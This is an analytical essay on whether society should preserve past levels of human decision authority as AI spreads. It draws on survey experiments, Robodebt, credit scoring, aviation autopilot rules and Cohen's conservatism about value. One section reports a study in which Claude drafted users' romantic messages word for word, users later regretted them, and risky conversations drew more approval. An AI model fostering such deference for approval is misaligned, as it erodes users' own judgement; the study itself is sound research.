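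Participants also rated how serious and worrying the mistakes were, on a scale from 1 to 6. In admissions, they judged the program's mistakes more harshly than the human's in both cases, by 0.78 points when humans were in place and by 0.31 points when the program was. The gap shrank mainly because they became stricter about the human. So people seem to object somewhat to errors by machines for reasons other than the status quo, even if this objection has less influence on what they recommend.

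The experiments don't show that participants were wrong to prefer the existing decider. Tariq and colleagues changed three facts at once, and at least two of them are good reasons to keep a system. If 85 per cent of colleges use something, it probably works reasonably well, and if replacing it is expensive, avoiding a few mistakes may not justify the cost. Tariq and colleagues say that favouring the conventional option could be rational. The scenarios were also fictional and the error rates high, so people might care less about which decider is already in place when both make few errors.

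There was also no group for whom neither humans nor programs were already in place. If being in place increases support for humans and programs equally, about 61 per cent of such a group would recommend humans for admissions and 55 per cent for checking loudspeakers, halfway between the two results for each task. But the increases may not be equal, and only a neutral group would show whether they are. Samuelson and Zeckhauser included a neutral group in their investment question, and *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reuses their design with chatbots, but neither study covers whether a person or a machine should decide.

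A fuller test would apply the same design to decision authority. One group would read that staff at a benefits office have always decided claims, another that a program has always decided them, and a third that the office is about to open. All three would see the same error rates and learn that switching costs nothing. Each person would say what share of claims staff should decide. Suppose the average answers were 70, 40 and 55 per cent. The 30-point difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the existing arrangement, and the third group's 55 per cent would be the best guide to what people want without that effect.

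Asking for a share would also fix a problem with the existing questions. A choice between a human and an algorithm leaves out the option of a program recommending and a person deciding. The results are also easy to misread. If 72 per cent of people want humans to handle admissions, that doesn't mean humans should handle 72 per cent of applications, because nearly all of those people might be content for a program to deal with the easy ones.

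A survey respondent who supports giving an official the "final say" could want the official to study every claim, or to be able to step in when something goes wrong. Those two arrangements require very different amounts of human work. Researchers would probably learn more by asking whether an official who approves 400 recommendations a day has the final say than by asking again whether people are for or against machines making decisions.

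A short scenario cannot fully put people in a world where programs have always decided, because participants who read about an imaginary college still know that people usually run admissions in real life. Tariq and colleagues suggest studying fields where algorithms are already standard, which would be closer to the comparison of two job centres. Experience may also change how people view human deciders. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people judged human deciders more harshly after researchers prompted them to think about AI making the decisions. Support for human authority could therefore fall simply because people have a new standard of comparison, even if human decisions are as good as before.

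### How people use Claude

People's survey answers may differ from what they do when they want help. Sharma and colleagues, who judge disempowerment by people's own values, studied conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used a privacy-preserving tool in which one Claude model removed conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model checked the rest for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs and for users who left moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI, and rated the risk of each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

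Sharma and colleagues checked some of the ratings against human ones, and more than 95 per cent were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated everything as mild would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The exact rates are therefore less certain than one would expect from the sample size.

Even the most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations, but the rates varied a lot by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried some moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Software made up around 40 per cent of all conversations, so the overall average understates how common these risks are when people ask about their private lives.

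In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to someone they were attracted to. Claude wrote the messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in this way in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs that people had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

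Users nevertheless seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of conversations on which people had left feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest this could show a weakness of training AI on short-term approval, or a robust human desire to defer.

This is compatible with the surveys in which most people want humans to decide serious matters. The survey questions are mostly about who should have power over other people's applications or treatment, while Claude's users hand over decisions of their own and can ignore the answer. Claude's users also differ from the people surveyed, since anyone who strongly objects to taking advice from AI is unlikely to use Claude. These choices are also compatible with the control premium. Participants in the quiz readily gave up control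 when they thought their partner was much more likely to be right, and a nervous person may well think that Claude writes better messages than she does.

Such users keep their decision authority as long as they could still decide otherwise. Someone who reads a draft, likes it and sends it unchanged has kept that authority. A few users told Claude that they couldn't think for themselves, and they may no longer have been able to use their power to decide. Counting how often people follow Claude's advice would not show this difference, just as counting how often decisions are overruled in an office does not.

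The study also has no comparison with life before AI. People have always asked friends, priests and fortune-tellers what to do about their relationships, but nobody has rated a comparable sample of those conversations on the same scale. So Sharma and colleagues can't show that people now defer more than they used to. A return to the old level also might not help those who deferred to bad advice before.

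The thumbs-up ratings are a poor guide to a target level for a different reason. Users gave them before they knew how things would turn out. A better study would ask the same people several months later whether they were glad they had taken the advice and would want to rely on Claude as much next time. If most said yes, it would be hard to object to their reliance just because people used to manage without Claude.

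## The historical record: who decided before AI and what survival shows

Anyone who wants to return to the level of human control before AI has to say which year and which decisions they mean. American lenders began using statistical scores in the 1950s, while Australian welfare officers still checked suspected overpayments by hand in 2014. Returning to the 2014 level would therefore keep a good deal of automation that hardly anyone now thinks of as AI.

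### Loans and shares

In the 1930s, an American who wanted to buy furniture on credit had to satisfy a manager, who judged the applicant's income and character much as he liked. In 1941 the economist David Durand studied about 7,200 instalment loans and showed how lenders could score borrowers by adding up points for facts such as time in the same job. Fair Isaac began selling scoring systems in 1958. In a 1996 survey by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, 97 per cent of the banks questioned about credit cards used scores to approve applications. The economist Loretta Mester reported a year later that approving a small-business loan traditionally took about twelve and a half hours, and that scoring could cut this to well under an hour.

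Going back to 1950s lending would give lenders' staff more authority, but it would not obviously help borrowers. Until Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, a lender could generally refuse a woman because of her sex or insist on her husband's signature. Credit scores can be unfair too, for instance if they are based on loans that prejudiced managers made. But a borrower in 1955 had little power over the decision and often no way to find out the reason for it.

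Share trading changed later and faster. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a dealer called a specialist used to match buyers with sellers in each share. By 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, noted that by most estimates more than half of all trading came from firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second.

On 6 May 2010, a program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion for an investment fund. Prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. According to the regulators' report, the futures market steadied after an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, which was too short for people to meet and decide what to do. Afterwards, people cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. They could no longer decide each trade as it happened, but they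 still wrote the rules and could undo some of the results.

Markets run mostly by people could also fail badly. In October 1987, when people still handled much of the trading, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6 per cent in a day, although programmed selling probably contributed.

### Autopilots above 29,000 feet

Until January 2005, controllers in the United States kept aircraft flying above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halved that distance for flights up to 41,000 feet in *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum in Domestic United States Airspace* (2003). This gave controllers 13 flight levels instead of seven and let more aircraft fly at the height where they burn least fuel. Other regions had used the closer spacing since 1997, and the FAA counted about 10 million safe flights.

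FAA regulations (2012) require aircraft flying this close together to have an automatic system that can hold altitude to within 65 feet in calm air, or 130 feet for some older types. Under the FAA's guidance to pilots, *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019), pilots must leave this system on in level cruise, but they may switch it off to rebalance the controls or when turbulence requires it. They also compare their altimeters about once an hour. If the system fails, they tell the controller, who moves other traffic further away. This guidance doesn't support Lobel's claim that the arrangement proves the aviation industry already keeps humans out of the loop in its riskiest conditions.

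The machine holds the altitude in routine conditions, and people watch it and take over in some of the harder ones. The requirement to use it seems to have become stricter over time. A pilot posting on an airline forum as POPA (2007) quoted earlier guidance in which the FAA wrote that the system "should" be on, whereas the 2019 version uses "must".

The FAA also considered making the change gradually. Some operators wanted to start with only a few altitudes or routes, but in simulations a phased start increased controllers' workload and the risk of error. The FAA dropped another plan, which pilots' unions had opposed as complex and unsafe, to let controllers use the closer spacing at their discretion before the official date.

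A small step away from the old spacing would have made things worse, so in that respect the old spacing was a local optimum. A complete change was still an improvement, as far as the FAA could tell. This matters for the reversal test because an experimenter who tried only small steps could have concluded that 2,000 feet was the best distance.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover benefits that the government thought it had overpaid. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran on a large scale from September 2016. A computer system compared the income that people had reported to the welfare agency with the totals that employers had reported to the tax office. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's long extract from the official inquiry, describes how the work changed:

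| | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 20,000 reviews a year | 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years |
| Who had to find the pay records | An officer, who could require them from the employer | The recipient, who had to respond online |
| Averaging income over a period | In limited cases, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient supplied nothing better |

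Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging income over a longer period could produce a debt that the person did not owe. Suppose a student earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while on the benefit. If her employer has listed the whole year as her period of work, the system spreads the money over 26 fortnights, counts $1,000 as income in each, and calculates that she was overpaid.

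By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The government later admitted it had no proper legal basis for such debts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

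This case in part strongly supports the old level of human control, because an officer who could ask an employer for the actual dates of work would have caught the student's case. But people still made the most important decision, which was to treat an average as proof of debt. Officials designed that rule and ministers approved the scheme, after government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff ran a manual version that still relied on the employers' totals when people didn't respond. Putting a person in charge of each file would have helped only if that person had been free to reject the average.

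The old process also limited the damage because it was slow. Officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, and at its height Robodebt sent out that many notices a week. The old limit existed because officers' time was expensive, not because anyone had designed it as a safeguard. Similarly, Polish caseworkers had wide discretion because of a small budget.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to challenge them, published rules that outside experts could check, and a body to audit the systems. It also recommended more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. It did not recommend a return to 20,000 manual reviews. Its recommendations amount to a target level of human control based on what had gone wrong, and in some respects they would involve humans more than before.

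### Two early laws

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, called SAFARI, to link official files through a single identity number. The outcry led to a law on computers and freedom in January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

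French lawmakers therefore wanted a stricter rule for judges than for officials and banks. In the United States, the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act set statistical standards for credit scores and did not require a person to review each one. The two countries answered much the same question differently, decades before modern AI. Someone who wants to restore the human role in lending as it was in 1978 has to choose between the two approaches.

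Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 data protection directive extended the French idea. It gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated things like their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Governments could allow exceptions, for example for contracts if the person could give their point of view. When the European Commission explained its proposal in 1992, it worried that a computer's result might look so objective that officials would give it too much weight and abandon their own responsibility for the decision.

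The word "solely" made the rule easy to avoid, because a bank could have an employee sign every refusal. The EU's current law, which Lobel quotes, still has that word. The EU's highest court did not rule until December 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. So a researcher can't determine even from the written law how much authority people had in 1995. Some bank employees whose involvement satisfied the rule may have had no practical power to decide otherwise.

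### Humans as a whole and most people

Before computers, people made every decision. In that sense, human authority was complete in both 1300 and 1900, but most people had very little of it. French women first voted in 1945, and in much of the American South, officials kept most black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

Gilens and Page (2014) tried to measure how much influence ordinary Americans had on their government. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, they collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with average incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whose views stood in for those of the economic elite. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

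Average citizens' views seemed to matter when Gilens and Page looked at them alone. But when they put average citizens, affluent people and interest groups into the same model, average citizens had almost no independent influence, while the other two groups had a good deal. The government adopted about 18 per cent of proposals that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four fifths supported. When 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43 per cent of the time. Gilens and Page partly blame a "status quo bias" in the political system. They use the term for hurdles such as the need for agreement between two houses of Congress and a president, not for a psychological tendency.

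Several political scientists dispute this reading. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that people in the middle may be well represented even if policy follows the affluent, because the two groups' views tend to move together. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) pointed out that the original model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and used simulations to argue that it could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens.

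These criticisms make it hard to maintain that average citizens had no influence. Still, people can get the result they want without having authority. If the affluent decided everything, people in the middle would get their way whenever the two groups agreed, and their lack of power would show only when the groups disagreed. The 185 disagreements are therefore the most informative cases, and an almost even split on them is encouraging. But the sample is small and counts trivial and momentous proposals equally, and a person at the 90th percentile is a prosperous professional, not a billionaire. The data, which end in 2002, leave open whether most Americans had a fair share of authority.

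### Were institutions healthy to begin with?

The gradual disempowerment argument starts from the premise that economies and states are "fairly aligned" with human interests. In 2026 a critic objected that this premise was too optimistic. The critic argued that people had become worse at understanding public affairs, and institutions worse at correcting their mistakes, before AI could have been to blame, and that this decline makes it easier for AI to spread without resistance.

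The evidence comes mostly from the United States. The share of adults with the lowest literacy scores rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, and pupils' progress had begun to weaken years before the pandemic. In 1987 the government stopped requiring broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues, and in later decades a few large companies bought many local stations. The evidence about government comes from Gilens and Page.

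If this is right, gradual disempowerment is more dangerous, because a society that has trouble noticing its mistakes is less likely to notice this one. The years just before AI are also a worse target, because restoring the human authority of 2019 would also restore the weaknesses of that time.

However, the critic's argument also relies on a historical level. Saying that broadcasting got worse after 1987 treats the earlier system as healthier, although a few national networks then chose most of the television news that Americans saw. The literacy figures show a decline in a skill, but adults who read poorly in 2023 may have more influence over their government than better readers whom officials kept from voting in 1950. A list of things that got worse is also weak evidence about the overall trend without a list of what got better. The objection does show that Kulveit and colleagues' premise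 needs evidence, but it doesn't establish when, if ever, institutions were in good health.

### The argument from survival

An old arrangement's survival might count in its favour even if nobody can prove that the arrangement was good. In 1790 Edmund Burke, an Irish-born politician who opposed the French Revolution, argued that each person's stock of reason is small and that people do better to draw on what nations have built up over the ages. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that groups try out different customs, often without understanding them, and that groups with useful customs tend to thrive and be copied. A custom can then contain knowledge that no member of the group could put into words.

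The writer G. K. Chesterton offered a more modest rule in 1929. A reformer who finds a fence across a road and sees no use for it shouldn't remove it until he knows why someone put it there.

The FAA in effect followed Chesterton's rule. Regulators had set the 2,000-foot gap because older altimeters became less accurate at high altitude, so the FAA required better instruments before it halved the gap. With Robodebt, officials removed a check whose purpose was known. Officers had asked employers for details because a yearly total doesn't show what somebody earned in a given fortnight, and the lawyers had explained why that mattered. Hayek had argued that much useful knowledge belongs to people on the spot. Here, employers knew which weeks somebody had worked, and averaging the yearly total discarded that knowledge.

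Burke and Hayek's argument is the social counterpart of the claim that evolution has already set human traits at their best levels. Bostrom and Ord's reasons for doubting that claim about intelligence amount to four conditions, which an old level of human authority would also have to meet.

Specialists on the trading floor kept markets orderly among people who traded at human speed. Programs now make most trades, so that job has largely gone. The role of a judge has changed much less, because people still need someone both sides can accept to settle their disputes.

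Spending twelve hours on a loan made sense when a quick decision meant a careless one. Better machines change this trade-off because they change how much time and accuracy are lost by having a human decide, as happened when the hypothetical benefits office bought its new program.

Trial and error takes time. People have had thousands of years to learn how to run a court, but many of the arrangements that AI now threatens are young. Mass consumer lending is about a century old, and Australia began matching tax and benefit records only some years before Robodebt. Trial and error also needs many attempts and a way for the bad ones to fail. Villages could copy their more successful neighbours, but a country has only one welfare agency, and treating people badly seldom forces it to close.

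*Selection for what people value.* An institution can survive without serving what most people value, by collecting taxes, winning wars or keeping a few powerful supporters happy. Slavery, for example, lasted for thousands of years. In a milder example, the hurdles Gilens and Page describe can keep a policy in place for decades even if most people want to change it.

Few past levels of human authority meet all four conditions. Hayek would not have defended most of them, because he distrusted official discretion and wanted governments to follow general rules. He might have been as suspicious of the Polish caseworkers as of the program that replaced their judgement.

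### Surviving and being the best

Even where the conditions partly hold, survival mostly shows that a level was good enough to avoid collapse. Suppose that an institution has the same probability $p$ of collapsing each year. Its chance of lasting a century is

$$(1-p)^{100}.$$

An institution with a 5 per cent risk of failing each year has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century, so surviving that long is good evidence that the risk was lower. The chance is about 61 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent, and about 90 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Survival therefore hardly helps to distinguish these two risks, although one is five times the other. It is even weaker evidence that the institution treated people well. Historians also hear more about institutions that survived than about similar ones that failed, which makes old arrangements look safer than they were.

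Some people apply the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. They argue that civilisation has lasted for thousands of years under human control, so it would be reckless to hand that control to something untried. The record does give some reason to fear a complete handover, because nobody has seen a civilisation survive without people in charge. But it gives very little reason to prefer the amount of authority that people had in 2015 to somewhat more or less, because civilisation lasted under rulers as different as pharaohs, feudal lords, dictators and elected parliaments.

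The old arrangements also survived in a world without the new machines, which further weakens the evidence. A bank that went back to approving every loan by hand might lose its customers to faster rivals, and a trader who worked as people did in 1980 would face programs that react in milliseconds. Human authority at the old level could therefore be less stable now, even if nobody decided to reduce it.

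Survival is better evidence when the reason for human authority has little to do with what machines can do. Very different societies have given people some way to appeal an official's decision, presumably because officials everywhere make mistakes and abuse their power. Computers haven't removed that reason. Robodebt's designers deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, which made it harder for people with incorrect debts to reach anyone who could fix the error.

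## Arguments that existing human authority deserves to be kept

An institution's long survival is weak evidence that it was the best one available. But some philosophers think people have reason to keep a valuable thing because it exists, even if they could replace it with something better. If these philosophers are right, someone who would rather keep existing human authority than improve on it is not necessarily mistaken.

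### Cohen's defence of existing value

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen spent most of his career arguing for socialism and equality, but shortly before his death in 2009 he also defended a kind of conservatism. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes it as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value" even when something more valuable could replace it. Philosophers call this conservatism about value.

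Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's conservatism with a statue. Suppose Michelangelo had carved his David from a unique piece of material and then realised that the same material would make an even more beautiful Eve. Everyone agrees that Eve would be better, but he would have to destroy David to carve her. On Cohen's view he should leave David alone, because making the swap would treat the statue as valuable only for its beauty, and so as replaceable by anything more beautiful.

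Cohen gives three reasons for the bias. First, a valuable thing matters as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it has. Second, it may matter to someone because of their history with it, as a wedding dress does. Third, people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

The bias has limits. In a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes the rule roughly as follows. If $x$ is the value of the existing thing, $y$ the value of its replacement and $\Delta(x)$ the extra weight that the existing thing gets, people should make the swap only if

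$$y - x > \Delta(x).$$

If David is worth 100 and gets an extra weight of 10, Eve has to be worth more than 110 to justify replacing David. Cohen accepted that a conservative will therefore pass up some improvements, and called conservatism "an expensive taste".

### How the reversal test comes out

Nebel uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias is sometimes rational. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Even if the new children are just as lovable, Job has reason to wish he had kept the first ones. He has this reason only because they existed, so a preference based on it is a sensible preference for the status quo.

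The same reasoning can help someone pass the reversal test. Suppose a woman opposes making people either more or less intelligent. She can say that either change would damage something valuable that already exists, such as a way of life built around people's current abilities. She doesn't have to claim that the present level is the best one. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence may still matter more than the damage.

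Someone who defends the current level of human control can answer the reversal test by saying that a change in either direction would damage something valuable. This answer is easy to give, since nearly any change damages something that somebody values. It removes the suspicion of status quo bias only if she can say what would be lost in each direction and why it is worth more than what people would gain.

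### Preferences that change with the starting point

Serious criminal cases in England go to a jury, while Dutch courts use only professional judges. Suppose a conservative thinks that the English should keep their juries and the Dutch should keep their judges, even if switching took no money or effort. She seems to contradict herself, because her view about England suggests that juries are better than judges, while her view about the Netherlands suggests the opposite.

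Nebel answers with an idea from Tversky and Kahneman, who described preferences as relative to a reference point. Write $J$ for juries and $P$ for professional judges, and let the subscript show which one a country already has. Her preferences are then

$$J \succ_J P \qquad \text{and} \qquad P \succ_P J.$$

The first claim is that juries are preferable where they already exist, and the second is that judges are preferable where they already exist. These claims are compatible, just as two parents can each prefer to keep their own child without contradicting each other.

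The philosopher Frederic Schick offers another response to the charge of inconsistency. His *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value* (1999) considers whether it is irrational to value gains and losses instead of final situations. According to Nebel, Schick would treat "a jury when we already have one" and "a jury when we have judges" as different things to prefer, so valuing them differently would not be inconsistent. Nebel objects that this would excuse almost any inconsistency, including choosing differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as lives saved or as deaths. He thinks people need an independent reason to treat the two situations as different, and that Cohen's principle supplies one.

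But consistency is a low standard, and Bader describes a case in which following Cohen's rule makes a mistake permanent. Suppose an office's old arrangement is worth 10, two alternatives are worth 11 and 13, and whatever exists gets an extra weight of 2.5. Under the rule, the office should move to 13, because the gain of 3 is greater than 2.5. But if it carelessly moves to 11, the remaining gain is only 2, so it should stay there, even though it should never have chosen that arrangement.

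Nebel also has a more speculative reason for comparing options with the status quo. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive, so A could be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. If so, there may be no overall ranking, and people may need a fixed point of comparison to decide anything. The status quo could be that point, but so could an arrangement from 2013 or one that has never existed. Nebel says only that the idea is worth considering.

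### Is it only status quo bias after all?

Nebel reports that Pugh and colleagues suspect Cohen's conservatism is a case of status quo bias. Cohen thought he could avoid the charge because Bostrom and Ord limit their test to judgements about consequences, while he was describing the right way to treat valuable things. Nebel shares the suspicion, arguing that a world may be better partly because people in it act rightly, so a claim about what they should preserve also bears on which outcome is better. But unlike Bostrom and Ord, he doesn't think that being a case of status quo bias makes the view irrational.

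Pugh and colleagues also doubt that a thing's existence alone gives us much reason to keep it. Suppose Michelangelo carves Eve from leftover material, without touching David, and a moment later thinks of an even better statue that would require destroying Eve. Giving up this Eve seems much easier than giving up David. Both statues exist, but Eve lacks David's long history and place in people's lives. Similarly, *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that many of Cohen's cases need no special principle, because historical significance is itself valuable and a replacement would lack it. If this is right, an eight-century-old jury system may have a strong claim to protection, but the working practices an office happened to have in the year before it bought a program have very little.

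The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues more bluntly that people's intuitions are poor evidence for Cohen's principle. People have a well-documented tendency to prefer whatever exists, so they would find the principle attractive even if it were false.

This objection has some force. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias in choices about municipal bonds, which people don't cherish, so it is clearly much broader than anything Cohen would defend. But people are more selective about which changes they resist than a general bias would predict. Nebel (2021) points out in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that nobody minds swapping one ten-dollar note for another, or a pleasant sensation for a slightly more pleasant one. The intuition about David may therefore come partly from the bias and partly from a better reason, and it is hard to tell by introspection how much comes from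 each.

The same post also presents a dilemma about how long a loss counts. If it counts once, a large enough gain outweighs it. For example, if replacing a child destroys 1,000 units of value but the new child would be 1,500 units happier, the parents should agree to the swap, which seems monstrous. If the loss instead counts for as long as the original would have lasted, a long series of replacements keeps making the world worse, even if each new person is happier than the last and everyone at the end is wonderfully happy.

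The first half of the dilemma is much less troubling for institutions than for children. Most people would accept that a good enough replacement could justify abolishing a court. An option in between is that the loss counts for a while and then fades. The philosopher Travis Quigley holds a view of this kind, and it fits how people get over the loss of an institution. Like the caseworkers' felt loss, a loss that fades couldn't justify keeping an old level of authority forever.

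### Preferences adapted to bad conditions

People who have few options sometimes come to want only what they can get. The economist Amartya Sen describes a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife who learn to be content with their lives. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that such preferences are no guide to what is good for the people who have them, because those preferences reflect status quo bias. If he is right that the bias causes these preferences, that is a problem for anyone who defends it.

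Dorsey relies on a principle that whether one life is better for someone than another doesn't depend on which of them is more likely to happen. Nebel replies that this would rule out good reasons, such as the cost of switching to the metric system. He offers a simpler explanation, that the housewife's preference is mistaken because domination is bad for her and gives her strong reasons not to want it. Her preference would be just as mistaken if domination were unusual.

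In Dorsey's harder case, a woman named Erin fails as a dancer, takes up painting, and trains herself to prefer it. Nothing is wrong with being a painter. Nebel thinks Erin may have some reason to remain a painter even if she learns that she could succeed as a dancer, because if she switched back she would lose an identity that has become part of her life. But that reason may be weak.

Nebel's reply seems right, and it means that people's contentment is weak evidence about human authority. A caseworker who has spent five years approving a program's scores may say she prefers it that way, and a borrower in 1955 may have been content to let a bank manager judge his character. To judge whether either arrangement was good for them, we need to know what they could do when a decision was wrong.

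### What different versions would protect

Most people who defend a past level of human control want to restore something that has at least partly gone. Cohen's principle is unhelpful to them. Nebel imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college where Cohen worked, admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If the new college has some value of its own, the principle gives people a reason to keep it but no reason to restore the old one. Likewise, if a program has decided benefit claims for ten years and does it fairly well, the principle favours keeping the program.

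Nebel therefore separates three kinds of conservatism, and Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, adds a fourth.

| Version | Why people should keep a thing | Reason to restore it after a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Existential (Cohen) | It exists and is valuable in itself | No |
| Attitudinal (Samuel Scheffler) | It is worth valuing, and people do value it | Yes, while they still value it |
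| Object-affecting (Nebel) | It matters for its own sake, and lasting longer is good for it | Sometimes |
| Attachment (Quigley) | People are attached to it, and losing it hurts them | Yes, but the reason fades |

The existential version may still be true. O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that Cohen's own examples don't favour his principle over ordinary theories of value, but offers a new one that does. It compares two endless histories. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed until something destroys it at a certain moment. In the second, the thing first appears at that moment and then lasts forever. Neither history contains the thing for longer, so anyone who still prefers the second, in which nothing valuable is destroyed, may share Cohen's attitude. Quigley is willing to grant this intuition but doubts that something so abstract explains why ordinary people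 hold on to what they have.

Nebel's version works best for people, whose lives can go well or badly for them. He is inclined to extend it to artworks, friendships and ecosystems too. It is less clear what it would mean for something to be good for an unemployment office, or why anyone should care about the office for its own sake. Quigley's version is easier to apply because it depends only on people and their attachments. He also thinks that a life of constant striving for improvement would be miserable, which gives people a reason to remain creatures who form attachments. But his version protects old ways of making decisions only to the extent that someone would miss them.

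### A number or a practice

All four versions concern things that someone could cherish, whereas a level of authority, such as people deciding 80 per cent of cases, is only a number. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, with new signs and vivid memories of driving on the right for every driver. Many people would say that staying on the left gives the British no reason to refuse. The percentage of cases that people decide looks much more like a side of the road than like a statue that someone could cherish.

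Practices such as juries, elections and professional judgement are better candidates for keeping than a numerical level of human control. A practice can survive while the numbers change a lot. The Pew Research Center found that only 2 per cent of defendants in American federal criminal cases went to trial in 2018, while 90 per cent pleaded guilty. The jury still exists, although it arguably matters less than it did. Conversely, an office could keep people deciding 80 per cent of cases but destroy their professional judgement by making them follow a checklist.

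A practice can change and still be kept. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly the same, and Pugh and colleagues note that the college had already put in plumbing and electricity without losing that identity. Medieval English jurors were often neighbours who already knew about the case, whereas a modern juror who knows the defendant usually has to step down, yet most people would call this the same institution. Whether it would still be a jury if a program summarised the evidence for the jurors, or suggested a verdict, depends on what juries are for, not on the share of cases they decide.

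The case for elections hardly depends on Cohen's argument. If a program could predict every result perfectly, people would still have good reason to vote, because voting is how they choose and remove their rulers. The same reason applies in a country that has never held an election, so by Nebel's test, support for elections isn't status quo bias.

Professional judgement is the hardest case. A good caseworker's ability to see that a form has left out what matters is an achievement, and something would be lost if nobody could do it any more. But preserving that skill requires only enough cases to keep it in practice. Suppose 20 caseworkers in the invented benefits office could do this by each deciding 500 varied cases a year. Together they would decide 10,000 of the office's 100,000 annual cases, or 10 per cent. This justifies a minimum share of human decisions, but one far below the old 80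 per cent and also below the 20 per cent that would produce the fewest errors.

Staying at 80 per cent to preserve a caseworker's craft would cause many more errors, and most of the harm would fall on claimants who lose their income. By contrast, a man who refuses to replace his favourite pencil eraser harms only himself.

### Unjust authority

Before 1974, American bank managers could refuse women loans, and this human decision authority had a long history. Nebel holds that conservatism gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, since neither has any value. Pugh and colleagues report that Cohen thinks justice always outweighs the conservative bias.

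The decision is harder when the same practice does both good and harm. One of those managers may have known his customers and lent to a reliable man whom a scoring system would have turned down. Nebel thinks that in most such cases the injustice matters more than the loss, but that people may still have reason to regret what they lose. They can also try to end the harm and keep the good, as when Congress banned discrimination by sex but left lenders free to use their judgement in other ways.

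Bader asks whether existing bad things deserve extra hostility if existing good things deserve extra protection. That would mean replacing a prejudiced manager with a slightly more prejudiced program merely because the manager already exists, and perhaps later replacing the program with something worse still. Nobody should want that, but Cohen didn't explain why the bias should work only in favour of good things.

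Quigley points out that people can become attached to an unjust arrangement without having done anything wrong, because what justice requires may change. His example is suburban housing, which people may have chosen innocently before anyone knew what it would do to the climate. A caseworker could be in the same position if her error rate was acceptable when nobody could do better, since it may become unfair to claimants once a more accurate program exists. Quigley thinks taking away what she is attached to would be a real harm even if justice demands it. That is a reason to help her through the change, for instance with retraining, but claimants shouldn't have to put up with avoidable mistakes for her sake.

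### A right to a human decision

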